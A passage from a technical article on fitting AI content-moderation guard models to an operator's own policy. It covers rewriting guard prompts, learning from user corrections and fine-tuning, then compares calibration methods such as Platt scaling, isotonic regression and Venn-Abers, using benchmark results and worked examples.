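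Existing guards came close to that. Llama Guard 4 had a Policy Shift Score of 1.6, and two guards built for images, GuardReasoner-VL-3B and SafeGuard-VL-RL, had 3.2 and 4.0. The image guards' F1 scores, which Song and colleagues call nontrivial, were 59.2 and 51.0. Blocking everything would give an F1 of about 67, because about half the cases are violations. The image guards' accuracy was only 52% and 53%.

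*ShieldGemma 2* (2025) reports tests of an image guard on UnsafeBench, a public dataset whose category definitions differed from Google's. Google's ShieldGemma Team relabeled part of the test set under Google's policies. For example, it relabeled images from the dataset's self-harm category under a policy on dangerous content, which covers instructions for suicide. So few positives remained for danger and violence that the team reported only false positive rates for those categories. LlavaGuard, another image guard, applied its original policy to the relabeled images and flagged 73% of those that Google's danger policy allowed and 87% of those that the violence policy allowed.

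In *PolyGuard*, Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025) found a much smaller effect. They had GPT-4o label the prompts in two multilingual test sets twice, once under Llama Guard 3's policy and once under Aegis-Guard's. On the English prompts in XSafety, each guard's F1 was about three points higher with labels from its own policy (60.8 versus 57.5 for Llama Guard 3, and 69.5 versus 66.6 for Aegis-Guard). On MultiJail, no guard's F1 differed by as much as one point between the two sets of labels.

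Both of those policies are broad, and they probably agree on most openly harmful prompts. An operator with another broad policy may therefore need little more than a new threshold. The support service's rule divides a single category, so its situation is closer to PolicyShiftBench.

### Combining category scores

When the overall score can't separate violations from allowed messages, several category scores together sometimes can. Hosted services already supply such scores. For a guard that reads its policy from the prompt, Inan and colleagues obtained category scores by listing only one category in the prompt and running the guard once for each. The operator can then fit a logistic model to local labels:

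$$\ln\frac{P(Y=1)}{P(Y=0)} = \beta_0 + \sum_k \beta_k\,\ell_k$$

Here $\ell_k$ is the log-odds of the score for category $k$, and the weights $\beta_k$ come from the data. The support service might find a large positive weight for "encouragement or instructions" and a small or negative one for self-harm in general.

Suppose a second score flags 80% of the service's violations, 10% of other talk of self-harm and 1% of everything else, and that within each kind of message its flags are independent of the first guard's. If the service acts only on messages that both scores flag, it acts on about 182 a day, of which 144 are violations. Precision rises from 25% to 79%, but the miss rate also rises, to 28%.

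A few hundred labels may be enough for a model of this size, but only if they include enough violations. At 2% prevalence, 500 randomly chosen messages contain about ten, too few to fit more than one or two weights reliably. Inan and colleagues didn't test such a combination, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Their results suggest the gain depends on how well the categories match the local rule. On OpenAI's moderation set, Llama Guard ranked prompts less well for individual categories than for "unsafe" overall, partly because its taxonomy doesn't distinguish hate, calls for violence and violence as OpenAI's does.

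Kim, Miculicich and colleagues (2026), in *LiSA*, prove a bound that helps decide where more information is worth the effort. Consider a group of messages that the guard treats alike. If the group makes up a share $P$ of traffic and a fraction $\eta$ of it are violations, splitting the group can lower the overall error rate by at most

$$P \cdot \min(\eta,\ 1-\eta)$$

For the support service's flagged messages, this is 0.0728 × 0.247, or 1.8 percentage points. For the unflagged messages it is 0.2 points, although there are nearly thirteen times as many. The bound weights misses and false alarms equally. A service that cares more about misses would give the unflagged messages more weight.

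### Rewriting the guard's instructions

If a guard reads its policy from the prompt, the operator can replace that policy with the local one and needs labels only to check the result. Removing a whole category is the easiest change for Llama Guard, because in some of its training examples Inan and colleagues deleted the violated categories from the prompt and changed the label to "safe".

The measured gains vary. On OpenAI's moderation set, Llama Guard's area under the precision-recall curve was 0.837 with its own categories and 0.847 with OpenAI's. The ShieldGemma Team tested LlavaGuard on about 500 synthetic images per policy, using both its original prompt and Google's policies and template. With Google's policies and template, F1 rose from 63.0 to 80.0 for sexual content, from 80.3 to 85.8 for danger and from 53.8 to 57.0 for violence. LlavaGuard still flagged about 80% of the images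 in the violence test, although only 32% were violations. The team changed the template and the policy together, so the policy text may not account for the whole gain.

Unusual rules are harder to convey this way. In *Llama Guard 2 with custom categories not producing good outputs*, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, celmore25 described a bank's rule against discussing its competitors. Llama Guard 2 answered "safe" when a user asked about a named competitor. According to a reply from Meta, the message scored 0.020 under the original rule and 0.148 under a longer one that named competitors. Adding a statement that the conversation did involve a competitor raised the score only to 0.202, even though that statement practically supplied the answer. Meta's advice in the reply was to choose a new threshold or fine-tune the guard. One message isn't enough to tell whether the ranking improved,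 because the new wording might have raised the scores of allowed messages just as much.

Adding examples to the prompt can improve results beyond what the policy text achieves alone. Inan and colleagues included two to four per category, including safe messages that resembled violations. With these and the category descriptions, Llama Guard's result on OpenAI's set rose from 0.847 to 0.872, above the 0.856 of OpenAI's own moderation service at the time. A few dozen labeled examples would be enough for most policies. The operator can't reuse them in the calibration set, because their labels are already in the prompt. Any change to the prompt also changes the scores, so earlier thresholds and adjustments no longer apply.

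### Learning from user corrections

LiSA, Kim and colleagues' system, stores rules drawn from the guard's mistakes and leaves the guard's weights unchanged. At the end of each day, it receives the cases the guard got wrong, with corrected labels. A stronger language model turns them into general rules, for example that people in confidential roles may share public information. When similar cases have opposite labels, LiSA also stores narrower rules for each side of the boundary. For each new case, it retrieves the most similar rules and adds them to the guard's prompt.

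A general rule drawn from one or two reports could do harm, so LiSA waits for more evidence before using it. If $s$ cases support a rule and $c$ contradict it, LiSA computes the 5% quantile of a Beta$(1+s,\,1+c)$ distribution, a cautious estimate of how often the rule is right. It uses the rule only if this value is at least 0.55. With no contradictions, the quantile is $0.05^{1/(s+1)}$, which is 0.549 after four supporting cases and 0.607 after five, so LiSA starts using the rule after the fifth. With one contradiction, the rule needs about seven supporting cases.

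Kim and colleagues tested LiSA on two privacy benchmarks and one of harmful requests to AI agents. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as the guard, the average macro-F1 (the mean of the F1 scores for the two classes) rose from 0.818 to 0.962. When the researchers flipped 20% of the reported labels, macro-F1 was still 0.917, compared with 0.854 if the system used general rules without waiting for evidence. With correct labels, macro-F1 was 0.931 without the narrow rules, so most of the gain didn't depend on them.

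Reproducing these results in practice would mean checking all 300 to 500 queries. The simulations ran for ten days with 50 queries a day, or five days with 60. The guard learned only from its mistakes, probably fewer than a hundred per benchmark, but the simulation reported every one. Users who report problems on their own are likely to report wrongly blocked messages more often than missed violations.

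The corrections can't serve as a calibration set either, because they contain only errors. When the guards in these tests had a memory to consult, they wrote out their reasoning and then a verdict, so there may be no graded score left to adjust.

### Guards that follow a supplied policy, and fine-tuning

Some newer guards learn during training to apply whatever policy the operator supplies. *SafePyramid* (2026), a benchmark for this ability, notes that these guards handle user-provided policies in substantially different ways. Song and colleagues' own guard, PolicyShiftGuard, shows how such training can work. It trains on pairs of prompts with the same image, one with a policy that blocks the image and one with a policy that passes it. Part of the training loss is

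$$\max\big(0,\ m - [\,s_{\text{block}} - s_{\text{pass}}\,]\big)$$

where $s_{\text{block}}$ and $s_{\text{pass}}$ are the guard's scores for "unsafe" under the two policies. The loss is zero only when the first exceeds the second by a margin $m$, so the score has to depend on the policy as well as the image.

The 7-billion-parameter version scored an F1 of 76.9 on PolicyShiftBench, compared with 20.6 for its base model, and a Policy Shift Score of 72.1, compared with 4.8. Without the pair loss, F1 was 59.2. The released training set has 9,816 examples labeled by models and rules, and an operator who adopts the finished guard needs its own examples only for testing and calibration.

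The guard's accuracy was 86.3% on policies it had trained on and 69.9% on new ones, and most operators' policies are new to it. Google's general-purpose Gemini 3 Flash, with no special training, reached 78.3% on the new policies, although it took much longer per image and got fewer of the matched pairs right.

For text, Fatehkia and colleagues compared three policy-following guards with their own filter, PAM, on four policies that three people had labeled by hand. PAM doesn't read the policy when it runs. Language models generate prompts and responses that comply with or violate each rule, other models grade them, and a small model trains on the result. The only human labels it needs are for testing. These are the F1 scores without written reasoning:

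| Guard | Content for under-13s | Respect for vegan diets | Cultural alignment | Limits on medical advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20 billion parameters) | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.46 | 0.79 |
| DynaGuard (4 billion) | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.33 | 0.81 |
| Nemotron (4 billion) | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.53 |
| PAM (2 billion) | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.54 | 0.78 |

A guard that accepts a custom policy evidently may not follow it. Nemotron did better with reasoning switched on, scoring between 0.18 and 0.73, but still trailed the others. Part of the difficulty comes from the rules themselves. On the policy for under-13s, the agreement between each annotator and the average of the others was only 0.47, where 1 is perfect. If the people who label an operator's messages disagree that much, no guard can match their labels closely.

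Fine-tuning on examples labeled under the local definition can produce the largest gains, but it usually takes far more than a few hundred examples. Nandwana and colleagues trained a guard on 384,233 examples, about 174,000 of them synthetic, and it reached an F1 of 79.6% on Roblox's definition. The same model trained without the synthetic examples reached 20.3%. Models had generated and judged the synthetic examples using Roblox's policies, so the tuning was specific to the task, although the researchers say the guard achieved high accuracy "without requiring any task-specific tuning". GPT-4o reached 66.3% with no fine-tuning, so a capable general-purpose model is worth trying first.

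Starting from an existing guard reduces the number of labels needed for fine-tuning. Inan and colleagues fine-tuned both Llama Guard and the plain Llama 2 model on ToxicChat. Llama Guard needed only a fifth of the training data to match what Llama 2 achieved with all of it. ToxicChat has about 10,000 prompts, so a fifth of its training portion is at most about 2,000 labels.

A guard fine-tuned on one policy can become worse at following others. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (Song et al.) reports a macro-F1 of 32.8 on its five-policy image benchmark for QwenGuard, which had learned a fixed policy by ordinary fine-tuning. SafeGuard-VL-RL, trained on the same data with reinforcement learning, scored 45.6, and an untuned Qwen2.5-VL model scored 48.7. This matters little to an operator whose policy stays the same, but if the policy changes, the fine-tuned guard may be a worse starting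 point than the untuned model.

### Testing the ranking on local labels

An operator can find out whether it needs any of these remedies by measuring how well the guard ranks its own messages. The usual measure is the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. It is the probability that a randomly chosen violation scores higher than a randomly chosen allowed message, with ties counted as half:

$$\text{AUC} = P(S_{\text{violation}} > S_{\text{allowed}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(S_{\text{violation}} = S_{\text{allowed}})$$

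A value of 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is no better than chance.

The overall AUC can conceal the problem completely. For the support service, using only flagged or unflagged as the score, it is 0.94 under the developer's definition and 0.92 under the local one, even though precision has fallen from 74% to 25%. The reason is that 9,400 of the 9,800 allowed messages have nothing to do with self-harm and are easy to rank below the violations. Among self-harm messages alone, the AUC is 0.5. The test therefore has to look within topics:

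1. Label a sample under the local definition, and record the topic of every message, including the allowed ones.
2. Compute the AUC over the whole sample.
3. For each topic, compute it again, comparing violations only with allowed messages on the same topic.
4. Sort the sample into a few groups by score and find the share of violations in each. The highest share estimates the best precision that any threshold could give, and a share that falls as scores rise suggests that the rule targets middling scores.

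A small sample of flagged messages can reveal a serious failure to distinguish violations from allowed messages about self-harm. A hundred of the service's flags would include about 25 violations and 49 of these allowed messages. If the guard ranked them at random, the AUC between the two groups would usually fall between 0.36 and 0.64, so an AUC of 0.8 would be good evidence that the score distinguishes them. The sample covers only scores above the current threshold, but those are the scores that matter for an automatic block.

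If the ranking within a topic is good, adjusting the score or moving the threshold is enough. If the ranking is close to chance, the easiest remedies are rewriting the policy text and adding examples to the prompt. The operator can then rerun the same labeled messages, leaving out any that now appear in the prompt, and compare the AUC before and after the change. A sample of flagged messages may contain no violations of an added category, so the operator needs to look for those separately. They can search the unflagged messages by keyword for candidates, or write some test messages, and check whether these score any higher than ordinary traffic.

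## Fitting a score adjustment with Platt scaling or isotonic regression

If the guard ranks local messages well, the operator still has to estimate $r(s)$, the share of violations at each score. Counting violations in each score range takes more labels than most operators have. If the support service sorted 500 random messages, about ten of them violations, into ten score ranges, a single label could completely change the estimate for some ranges. A few hundred labels give a usable curve only if the operator limits the shapes it can take. Platt scaling allows one family of S-shaped curves with two adjustable numbers, while isotonic regression allows any curve that never falls as the score rises.

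### A logistic curve on the log-odds scale

Platt (1999) introduced the first method for support vector machines, classifiers whose outputs are unbounded numbers instead of probabilities. The trained classifier stays as it is, and a second, much smaller model converts its output to a probability. For a guard, the natural input to this second model is the log-odds of the score, $z = \ln(s/(1-s))$:

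$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(az+b)}}$$

The adjusted log-odds are therefore $az+b$. A slope $a$ of 1 and an intercept $b$ of 0 leave every score unchanged. A slope between 0 and 1 moves scores toward 0.5, which corrects overconfidence, and a slope above 1 moves them away from 0.5. The intercept shifts all log-odds by the same amount. For example, $b = -0.69$ halves the odds of a violation for every message. Flach's tutorial on calibration explains that such a shift is necessary when a classifier is overconfident for one class and underconfident for the other, because all its probabilities then have to go up, or all have to go down. The original Llama Guard probably had this problem, since it leaned toward "safe".

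The operator chooses $a$ and $b$ to minimize the log loss on the calibration set:

$$-\sum_i \big[\,t_i \ln p_i + (1-t_i)\ln(1-p_i)\,\big]$$

The target $t_i$ is 1 for a violation and 0 for an allowed message. At the minimum, the derivatives with respect to $b$ and $a$ are zero, which gives two conditions:

$$\sum_i (p_i - t_i) = 0 \qquad\qquad \sum_i z_i\,(p_i - t_i) = 0$$

In Platt scaling, fitting the intercept makes the average fitted probability equal to the share of violations in the calibration set, so that set has to be a random sample of traffic, or the operator has to reweight it. Fitting the slope prevents the probabilities from being too high at low scores and too low at high scores, or the reverse. Ordinary logistic regression software fits both parameters. *A Note on Platt's Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines* (Lin, Lin and Weng) gives pseudocode for a version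 that avoids numerical difficulties.

A straight line on the log-odds scale is exactly right if the log-odds of violations and of allowed messages follow two normal distributions with the same variance $v$. With means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ and prevalence $\pi$, Bayes' rule gives

$$\ln\frac{P(Y=1\mid z)}{P(Y=0\mid z)} = \frac{\mu_1-\mu_0}{v}\,z \;+\; \frac{\mu_0^2-\mu_1^2}{2v} + \ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

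The factor in front of $z$ is the slope, and the rest is the intercept. The support service doesn't meet this assumption, so the line is only an approximation there. Its allowed messages form two groups: ordinary messages with low scores and talk of self-harm with high scores.

Some software fits the curve to the raw score $s$ instead of its log-odds, which is a mistake for a guard. *Improving the Finite Sample Estimation of Average Treatment Effects* (2024) points out that no slope and intercept then return the original scores. If the scores were already calibrated, the adjustment would make them worse, and more labels wouldn't help. *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling* (2024) proves the same limitation and adds that it is easy to miss. A classifier trained on data with too many positives gives probabilities that are far too high, so even the wrong kind of curve improves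 them. Guards are often trained on such data, and an operator could easily take the improvement as proof that the method works.

Fitting on the raw scale does the most damage at low scores, where most traffic lies. Scores of 0.001 and 0.05 imply odds that differ by a factor of 53, but they are only 0.049 apart on the raw scale, so with a slope of 8 the fitted odds would differ by a factor of only 1.5.

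Scores of exactly 0 or 1 have infinite log-odds, so the operator can use the guard's logits instead or move such scores slightly inward, for example to 0.0001 and 0.9999. Berta and colleagues found that on vision models, whose scores are often extreme, fits on log-probabilities were never significantly worse than fits on logits. A hosted service that returns only scores is therefore probably good enough, unless it rounds them coarsely.

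### Platt's smoothed targets

In a small calibration set, every violation may happen to score higher than every allowed message. A steeper curve then always fits better, so the slope grows without limit and all probabilities go to 0 or 1. Platt's remedy was to replace the targets 1 and 0 with

$$t_+ = \frac{N_+ + 1}{N_+ + 2} \qquad\qquad t_- = \frac{1}{N_- + 2}$$

where $N_+$ and $N_-$ are the numbers of violations and allowed messages in the set. With 10 violations and 490 allowed messages, the targets are 0.917 and 0.002. According to *Probability Calibration Trees*, they follow from Bayes' rule with a uniform prior over the labels. The first is the classic estimate for the next case after $N_+$ successes in $N_+$ trials.

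Smoothing the targets slightly raises the average fitted probability when violations are rare. With 10 violations in 500 messages, the smoothed targets add up to 10.16 instead of 10, so the fitted probabilities are 1.6% too high on average. With only two violations, the targets add up to 2.5 and the probabilities are 25% too high on average, which is still a small error compared with the uncertainty in a count of two.

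### Which parameters a new definition requires

Temperature scaling is Platt scaling with a slope of $1/T$, where $T$ is the temperature, and no intercept. An intercept-only fit keeps the slope at 1 and estimates $b$. To see how much the choice of fit matters, suppose again that the support service uses only the guard's flags and starts from the developer's probabilities, 0.742 for a flagged message and 0.0065 for an unflagged one. The table gives the best fit of each kind to the local definition, as if the service had labeled a whole day's traffic.

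| Adjustment | Slope | Intercept | Flagged | Unflagged | Average | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 0.742 | 0.0065 | 6.0% | 0.033 |
| Temperature | 0.91 | 0 | 0.724 | 0.0100 | 6.2% | 0.032 |
| Intercept only | 1 | −2.08 | 0.264 | 0.0008 | 2.0% | 0.016 |
| Platt | 0.83 | −1.98 | 0.247 | 0.0022 | 2.0% | 0.016 |

The local prevalence is 2%, but temperature scaling leaves the average score at about 6%. It has no intercept, so fitting it does not force the average to match the labels. It also cannot move a score across 0.5, so no temperature can take the flagged messages from 0.742 to 0.247. Adjusting the intercept alone corrects nearly all of the error. Platt scaling is exact here only because two parameters can always fit two distinct scores.

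Fitting only an intercept is also correct in theory when the local rule only moves the cutoff along a severity scale that the guard's log-odds follow. In that case, the local log-odds for the game studio that forbids only explicit threats would be lower than the developer's by a constant. A very small sample supports about one parameter. With ten violations in the calibration set, the standard error of the intercept is at least $1/\sqrt{10}$, or 0.32, so the odds are uncertain by a factor of nearly two in each direction. Estimating a slope from the same ten violations would add uncertainty.

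Narrowing a category can change the shape of the curve as well as its height. If the guard's scores are calibrated for the developer's definition, the support service's $r(s)$ is $s/3$, which never exceeds one third. A Platt curve with a positive slope keeps rising toward 1. The one that matches the correct values at scores of 0.1 and 0.9 (0.033 and 0.30) gives 0.63 at 0.99, where the correct value is 0.33. The error is largest at the high scores where the service would consider automatic blocking.

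Beta calibration can level off. It gives the two ends of the scale separate weights:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a\ln s - b\ln(1-s) + c$$

Beta calibration is named after the beta distributions it assumes for the scores of the two classes. Setting $a = b$ gives Platt scaling. With $b = 0$, the log-odds have a ceiling of $c$. For the support service, $a = 1.2$, $b = 0$ and $c = -\ln 2$ give probabilities of 0.031, 0.179, 0.306 and 0.333 at scores of 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 1. The correct values are 0.033, 0.167, 0.300 and 0.333. The third parameter is useful only if the calibration set has enough high-scoring messages to show the ceiling.

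Quadratic scaling, a recent method that Berta and colleagues include in their benchmark, adds a term $\gamma z^2$ to the Platt line. This is the correct form if scores in the two classes are normally distributed with different variances. With a negative $\gamma$, the curve rises and then falls, so it could represent a rule that applies mainly to messages with middling scores, such as the ban on veiled hints in the earlier example. But the squared term is large for extreme scores. At a log-odds of −7, a $\gamma$ of 0.05 adds 2.45 to the log-odds, which makes the odds of a violation more than eleven times as high. An operator with few labels should check how the fitted curve changes the lowest scores, where most messages are.

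### Staying close to the original scores

A penalty can make a small calibration set safer to use. The operator adds a cost for moving away from the original scores to the log loss:

$$\lambda_a\,(a-1)^2 + \lambda_b\,b^2$$

With few labels, the penalty dominates and the scores hardly change. The log loss grows with the number of labels and eventually outweighs the penalty. The penalty is equivalent to a normal prior with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{2\lambda}$, so $\lambda_a = 2$ means the operator expects the slope to be within about 0.5 of 1.

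After a change of definition, the two parameters need different penalties. The operator has good reason to expect a large shift in the average, so $\lambda_b$ should be small or zero, but there is less reason to expect a very different slope. Ready-made logistic regression often applies a default penalty that pulls the slope toward 0 instead of 1, which moves all scores toward the same value. The operator can avoid this by including $z$ as a fixed offset in the log-odds and penalizing only the departure from it.

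Ensemble temperature scaling also keeps part of the original score. It averages the temperature-scaled score, the original score and the constant 0.5, with weights fitted to the labels. Berta and colleagues say the extra components protect against overfitting in small samples. But none of the three components has an intercept, and the constant sets a minimum probability. If its weight were 0.1, every message would get a probability of at least 0.05, more than double the support service's local prevalence.

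### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression makes no assumption about the shape of the curve except that it never falls. Among all such curves, it finds the function $m$ that minimizes

$$\sum_i \big(y_i - m(s_i)\big)^2$$

where $y_i$ is the label, as in the Brier score. The solution is a staircase, and the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm finds it quickly. ("Violators" here means neighbors in the wrong order and has nothing to do with policy violations.)

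1. Sort the labeled messages by score and start with each label as its own block.
2. Wherever a block has a higher average than the next one, merge the two and give every message in the new block the combined average.
3. Repeat until the averages never fall from one block to the next.

Suppose ten messages, ordered from lowest score to highest, have the labels 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1. The first two zeros stay as they are. The 1 in third place is followed by a 0, so the two merge into a block with an average of 1/2. The next label is 0, which is lower than 1/2, so it joins the block and the average falls to 1/3. The 1 in sixth place merges with the 0 after it, giving 1/2. The last three labels stay as they are. The fitted values are 0, 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 1/2, 1/2, 1, 1, 1.

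Isotonic regression has assigned a probability of 1 based on three labels. If 70% of messages at those scores were violations, three labeled messages would all be violations about a third of the time. A larger sample doesn't remove the problem at the top of the scale, because isotonic regression assigns a probability of 1 to the highest-scoring message in the calibration set whenever that message is a violation. At the support service, this would happen in about one sample in three, even though no score there implies a probability above one third.

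Isotonic regression has the opposite problem at the bottom of the scale, where it gives a probability of 0 to every score below that of the lowest-scoring violation. With hundreds of allowed messages in that range, the true probability may well be small, but an operator who multiplies it by millions of messages needs to know that it isn't zero.

The steps in isotonic regression also discard ranking information, because messages on the same step get the same probability even if the guard ranked them correctly. A strictly increasing curve, such as Platt's with a positive slope, keeps the whole ranking.

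### Smoother steps and less extreme probabilities

Centered isotonic regression removes most of the flat stretches. It assigns each block's average to the mean score of the block and draws straight lines between these points. Venn-Abers prediction addresses the extreme values. For each new message, it fits isotonic regression twice, once with the message added to the calibration set as an allowed message and once as a violation. The two fits give the new message two probabilities, $p_0$ and $p_1$. The usual way to combine them is

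$$p = \frac{p_1}{1-p_0+p_1}$$

The table shows all three methods applied to the ten labels, with scores spaced evenly from 0.05 to 0.95. The Venn-Abers columns are for a new message with the same score as the labeled one.

| Score | Label | Isotonic | Centered isotonic | Venn-Abers, $p_0$ to $p_1$ | Venn-Abers, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 to 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0.07 | 0 to 0.40 | 0.29 |
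| 0.25 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.25 to 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 0.35 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.25 to 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 0.45 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.25 to 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 0.55 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.33 to 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.65 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.33 to 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.50 to 1 | 0.67 |
| 0.85 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 to 1 | 0.75 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 to 1 | 0.80 |

Centered isotonic regression still gives a probability of 1 at the two highest scores and 0 at the lowest. Venn-Abers gives 0.80 at the highest score, which equals Platt's smoothed target for three violations, (3+1)/(3+2).

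The gap between $p_0$ and $p_1$ shows how much one more label could change the estimate. With ten labels, the gap is between 0.25 and 0.5. An operator could send messages with wide gaps to a human reviewer or label more examples at those scores.

Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026) emphasize that Venn-based methods have guarantees that hold for any distribution, provided the data are exchangeable. Venn-Abers guarantees that, of its two probabilities, the one corresponding to the message's true label is calibrated. The operator doesn't know which one that is, and the combined value has no such guarantee. When the two probabilities are close together, the combined value is close to the calibrated one.

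### Results from CalArena

CalArena, a benchmark by Berta and colleagues, is the largest comparison of these methods, with nearly 2,000 experiments. Each experiment takes one trained model's predictions on one dataset, fits the adjustments on a validation set and evaluates them on a test set. The 1,159 binary experiments consist of 832 with classical models on tabular data, 314 with newer models on tabular data, and 13 with vision models.

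The main measure is the fall in the Brier score after adjustment. Since no adjustment can improve discrimination, any fall must come from better calibration. If an adjustment merges different scores, the discrimination it loses raises the Brier score. Berta and colleagues ranked the methods by win rate, which is the share of competing methods that a method beat in each experiment, averaged over the experiments.

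Quadratic scaling, Platt scaling on log-odds and beta calibration had the highest average win rates across the three groups. All three are logistic models fitted to the logarithms of the original probabilities. A smoothing spline, which fits a flexible curve with a penalty on bends, came fourth. The table shows average improvements, multiplied by 100. A negative number means the adjustment made the predictions worse.

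| Method | Brier, classical tabular | Brier, newer tabular | Brier, vision | Log loss, classical tabular | Log loss, vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic scaling | 0.36 | 0.25 | 3.21 | 1.27 | 97.11 |
| Beta calibration | 0.34 | 0.25 | 3.17 | 1.22 | 111.55 |
| Platt on log-odds | 0.30 | 0.25 | 3.39 | 1.11 | 102.37 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.24 | 0.14 | 2.81 | 1.26 | 102.49 |
| Platt on raw scores | 0.16 | 0.05 | 1.08 | 1.02 | 109.52 |
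| Venn-Abers | 0.28 | 0.16 | 3.48 | 1.62 | 115.15 |
| Centered isotonic | 0.30 | 0.21 | 2.60 | −16.19 | −37.54 |
| Isotonic | 0.23 | 0.15 | 3.02 | −16.22 | −23.39 |
| Ten bins of equal count | −0.44 | −0.30 | 2.60 | −12.52 | −31.43 |

Isotonic regression improved the Brier score on average, but its probabilities of 0 and 1 made the log loss much worse, because one confident mistake can outweigh many good predictions. Centered isotonic regression had the same problem, as the ten-label example suggests it would. Venn-Abers avoided this problem and had the best log loss of all the methods on vision data.

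On classical tabular data, Platt scaling improved the Brier score about half as much when fitted to raw scores as when fitted to log-odds. On vision data, it improved the score about a third as much. On the tabular data, the raw-score version also had a lower win rate than leaving the scores alone. Its average gain was still positive, which suggests that large improvements in a few badly calibrated cases outweighed small losses in many others.

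The binning result is a good reason not to choose a method by expected calibration error (ECE). On classical tabular data, equal-count binning reduced ECE more than any other method but had the worst Brier score. Binning is still attractive in theory because its outputs are discrete, and only methods with discrete outputs can guarantee calibration for every possible distribution (Gupta and Ramdas, 2021, *Distribution-free calibration guarantees for histogram binning without sample splitting*). An operator who doesn't need that guarantee will usually get better probabilities from a smooth curve.

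Differences between the leading methods are small. On tabular data, the best average improvement in the Brier score was 0.0036, with a confidence interval that includes zero. These models were already well calibrated because they had trained on data labeled the same way as the test data. A guard under a new definition is probably more like the vision models, where adjustments helped far more, but the 13 vision experiments used only three datasets.

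CalArena contains no language-model data, which Berta and colleagues list as a limitation, and none of its experiments involves a change of definition. The second gap matters more for temperature scaling, which came close to Platt scaling on vision data but would do much worse wherever the average predicted probability has to shift. The benchmark's strongest lessons for guards are to fit on log-odds and to avoid probabilities of exactly 0 and 1, because both have a mathematical explanation.

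### How the number of labels affects the choice

The usual advice to prefer Platt scaling for small samples goes back to Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana's *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning* (2005). They trained ten types of model on eight binary problems and calibrated nine of the types with sets of 32 to 8,192 cases, doubling the size each time. They ran ten trials for each problem and measured squared error. Platt scaling beat isotonic regression for all nine types when the calibration set had fewer than about 200 to 1,000 cases, depending on the type of model. With 1,000 or more cases, isotonic regression was always at least as good.

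In a companion paper, *Obtaining Calibrated Probabilities from Boosting* (2012), the same researchers put the crossover for boosted decision trees at about 2,000 cases. In both papers, they explain that isotonic regression overfits more easily because it has more freedom.

These numbers include all cases, but an operator's sample will contain few violations. The eight problems averaged 27% positives, so a set of 1,000 cases had about 270. At a prevalence of 2%, a random sample would need nearly 14,000 messages to contain as many violations. If the number of positives determines the crossover, which is plausible, an operator with a few hundred random labels is far below it.

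Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana also found that, when the calibration set was small, both methods made predictions worse for models that were already well calibrated, namely neural networks, bagged trees and logistic regression. Part of that harm probably came from fitting the curve to raw probabilities. A curve fitted this way can't reproduce the original scores, which would explain why the researchers saw predictions pushed away from 0 and 1. A fit on log-odds with a penalty toward a slope of 1 should do less damage, but an operator whose guard already fits the local labels well has little to gain from any adjustment.

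Naive Bayes was the clearest exception to the preference for Platt scaling. Like many guard models, it tends to give scores too close to 0 and 1, and Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana considered Platt scaling's S-shaped curve the wrong correction for this. Isotonic regression did better with enough data. Their objection applies mainly when Platt scaling is fitted to raw scores. When it is fitted to log-odds, a slope below 1 corrects this overconfidence.

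Some more recent evidence supports isotonic regression. In *Labels in Extremes*, Ullah and Zhang (2024) tested nine models on seven datasets, mostly of text, where each item can have many labels and there may be millions to choose from. Isotonic regression reduced the calibration error to almost zero across models and datasets. However, they had plenty of data and used a form of ECE, which tends to favor methods that produce steps, as isotonic regression does. They recommend Platt scaling when data are scarce.

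*Low-Shot Validation* (2021) is harder to reconcile with the usual advice. Isotonic regression worked better than Platt scaling for rare categories with only tens of labels, which is close to an operator's situation. But the researchers used the calibrated scores to decide which examples to label and to estimate a classifier's performance, and they judged the two methods by the accuracy of that estimate. A calibration method can guide sampling well even if its probabilities are too crude to use for individual messages. The result is still a reason to doubt that Platt scaling is always better below some fixed number of labels.

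An operator can compare methods on its own data with cross-validation. The operator splits the calibration set into five parts with similar numbers of violations, fits each method on four parts, and computes the Brier score and log loss on the fifth, repeating this until each part has been the test set. If the set has ten violations, each part has only two, so a couple of unusual messages can determine which method scores best. With so few, it is safer to choose an intercept-only fit, or Platt scaling with a penalty on the slope, before looking at the results. Beta calibration and Venn-Abers are worth trying once the set contains many more violations, especially if a steady share of the highest-scoring messages are allowed.

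## Correcting for a different share of unsafe content

An intercept-only fit needs labels to estimate how far to shift the log-odds. If only the share of unsafe messages has changed, the operator can calculate the shift from the old and new shares, and can estimate the new share from unlabeled traffic. That would save a lot of labeling, but the assumption fails if the definition of "unsafe" has also changed.

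### The prior-odds correction

Under label shift, $P(x \mid y)$ stays the same and only $P(y)$ changes. A guard computes its score from the message alone, so the distribution of scores within each class also stays the same. Bayes' rule in odds form separates the two parts:

$$\frac{P(Y=1 \mid s)}{P(Y=0 \mid s)} = \frac{P(s \mid Y=1)}{P(s \mid Y=0)} \cdot \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

Only the last factor, the prior odds, depends on the prevalence $\pi$. If prevalence goes from $\pi_0$ to $\pi_1$, dividing the new equation by the old one gives

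$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \cdot \frac{\pi_1/(1-\pi_1)}{\pi_0/(1-\pi_0)}$$

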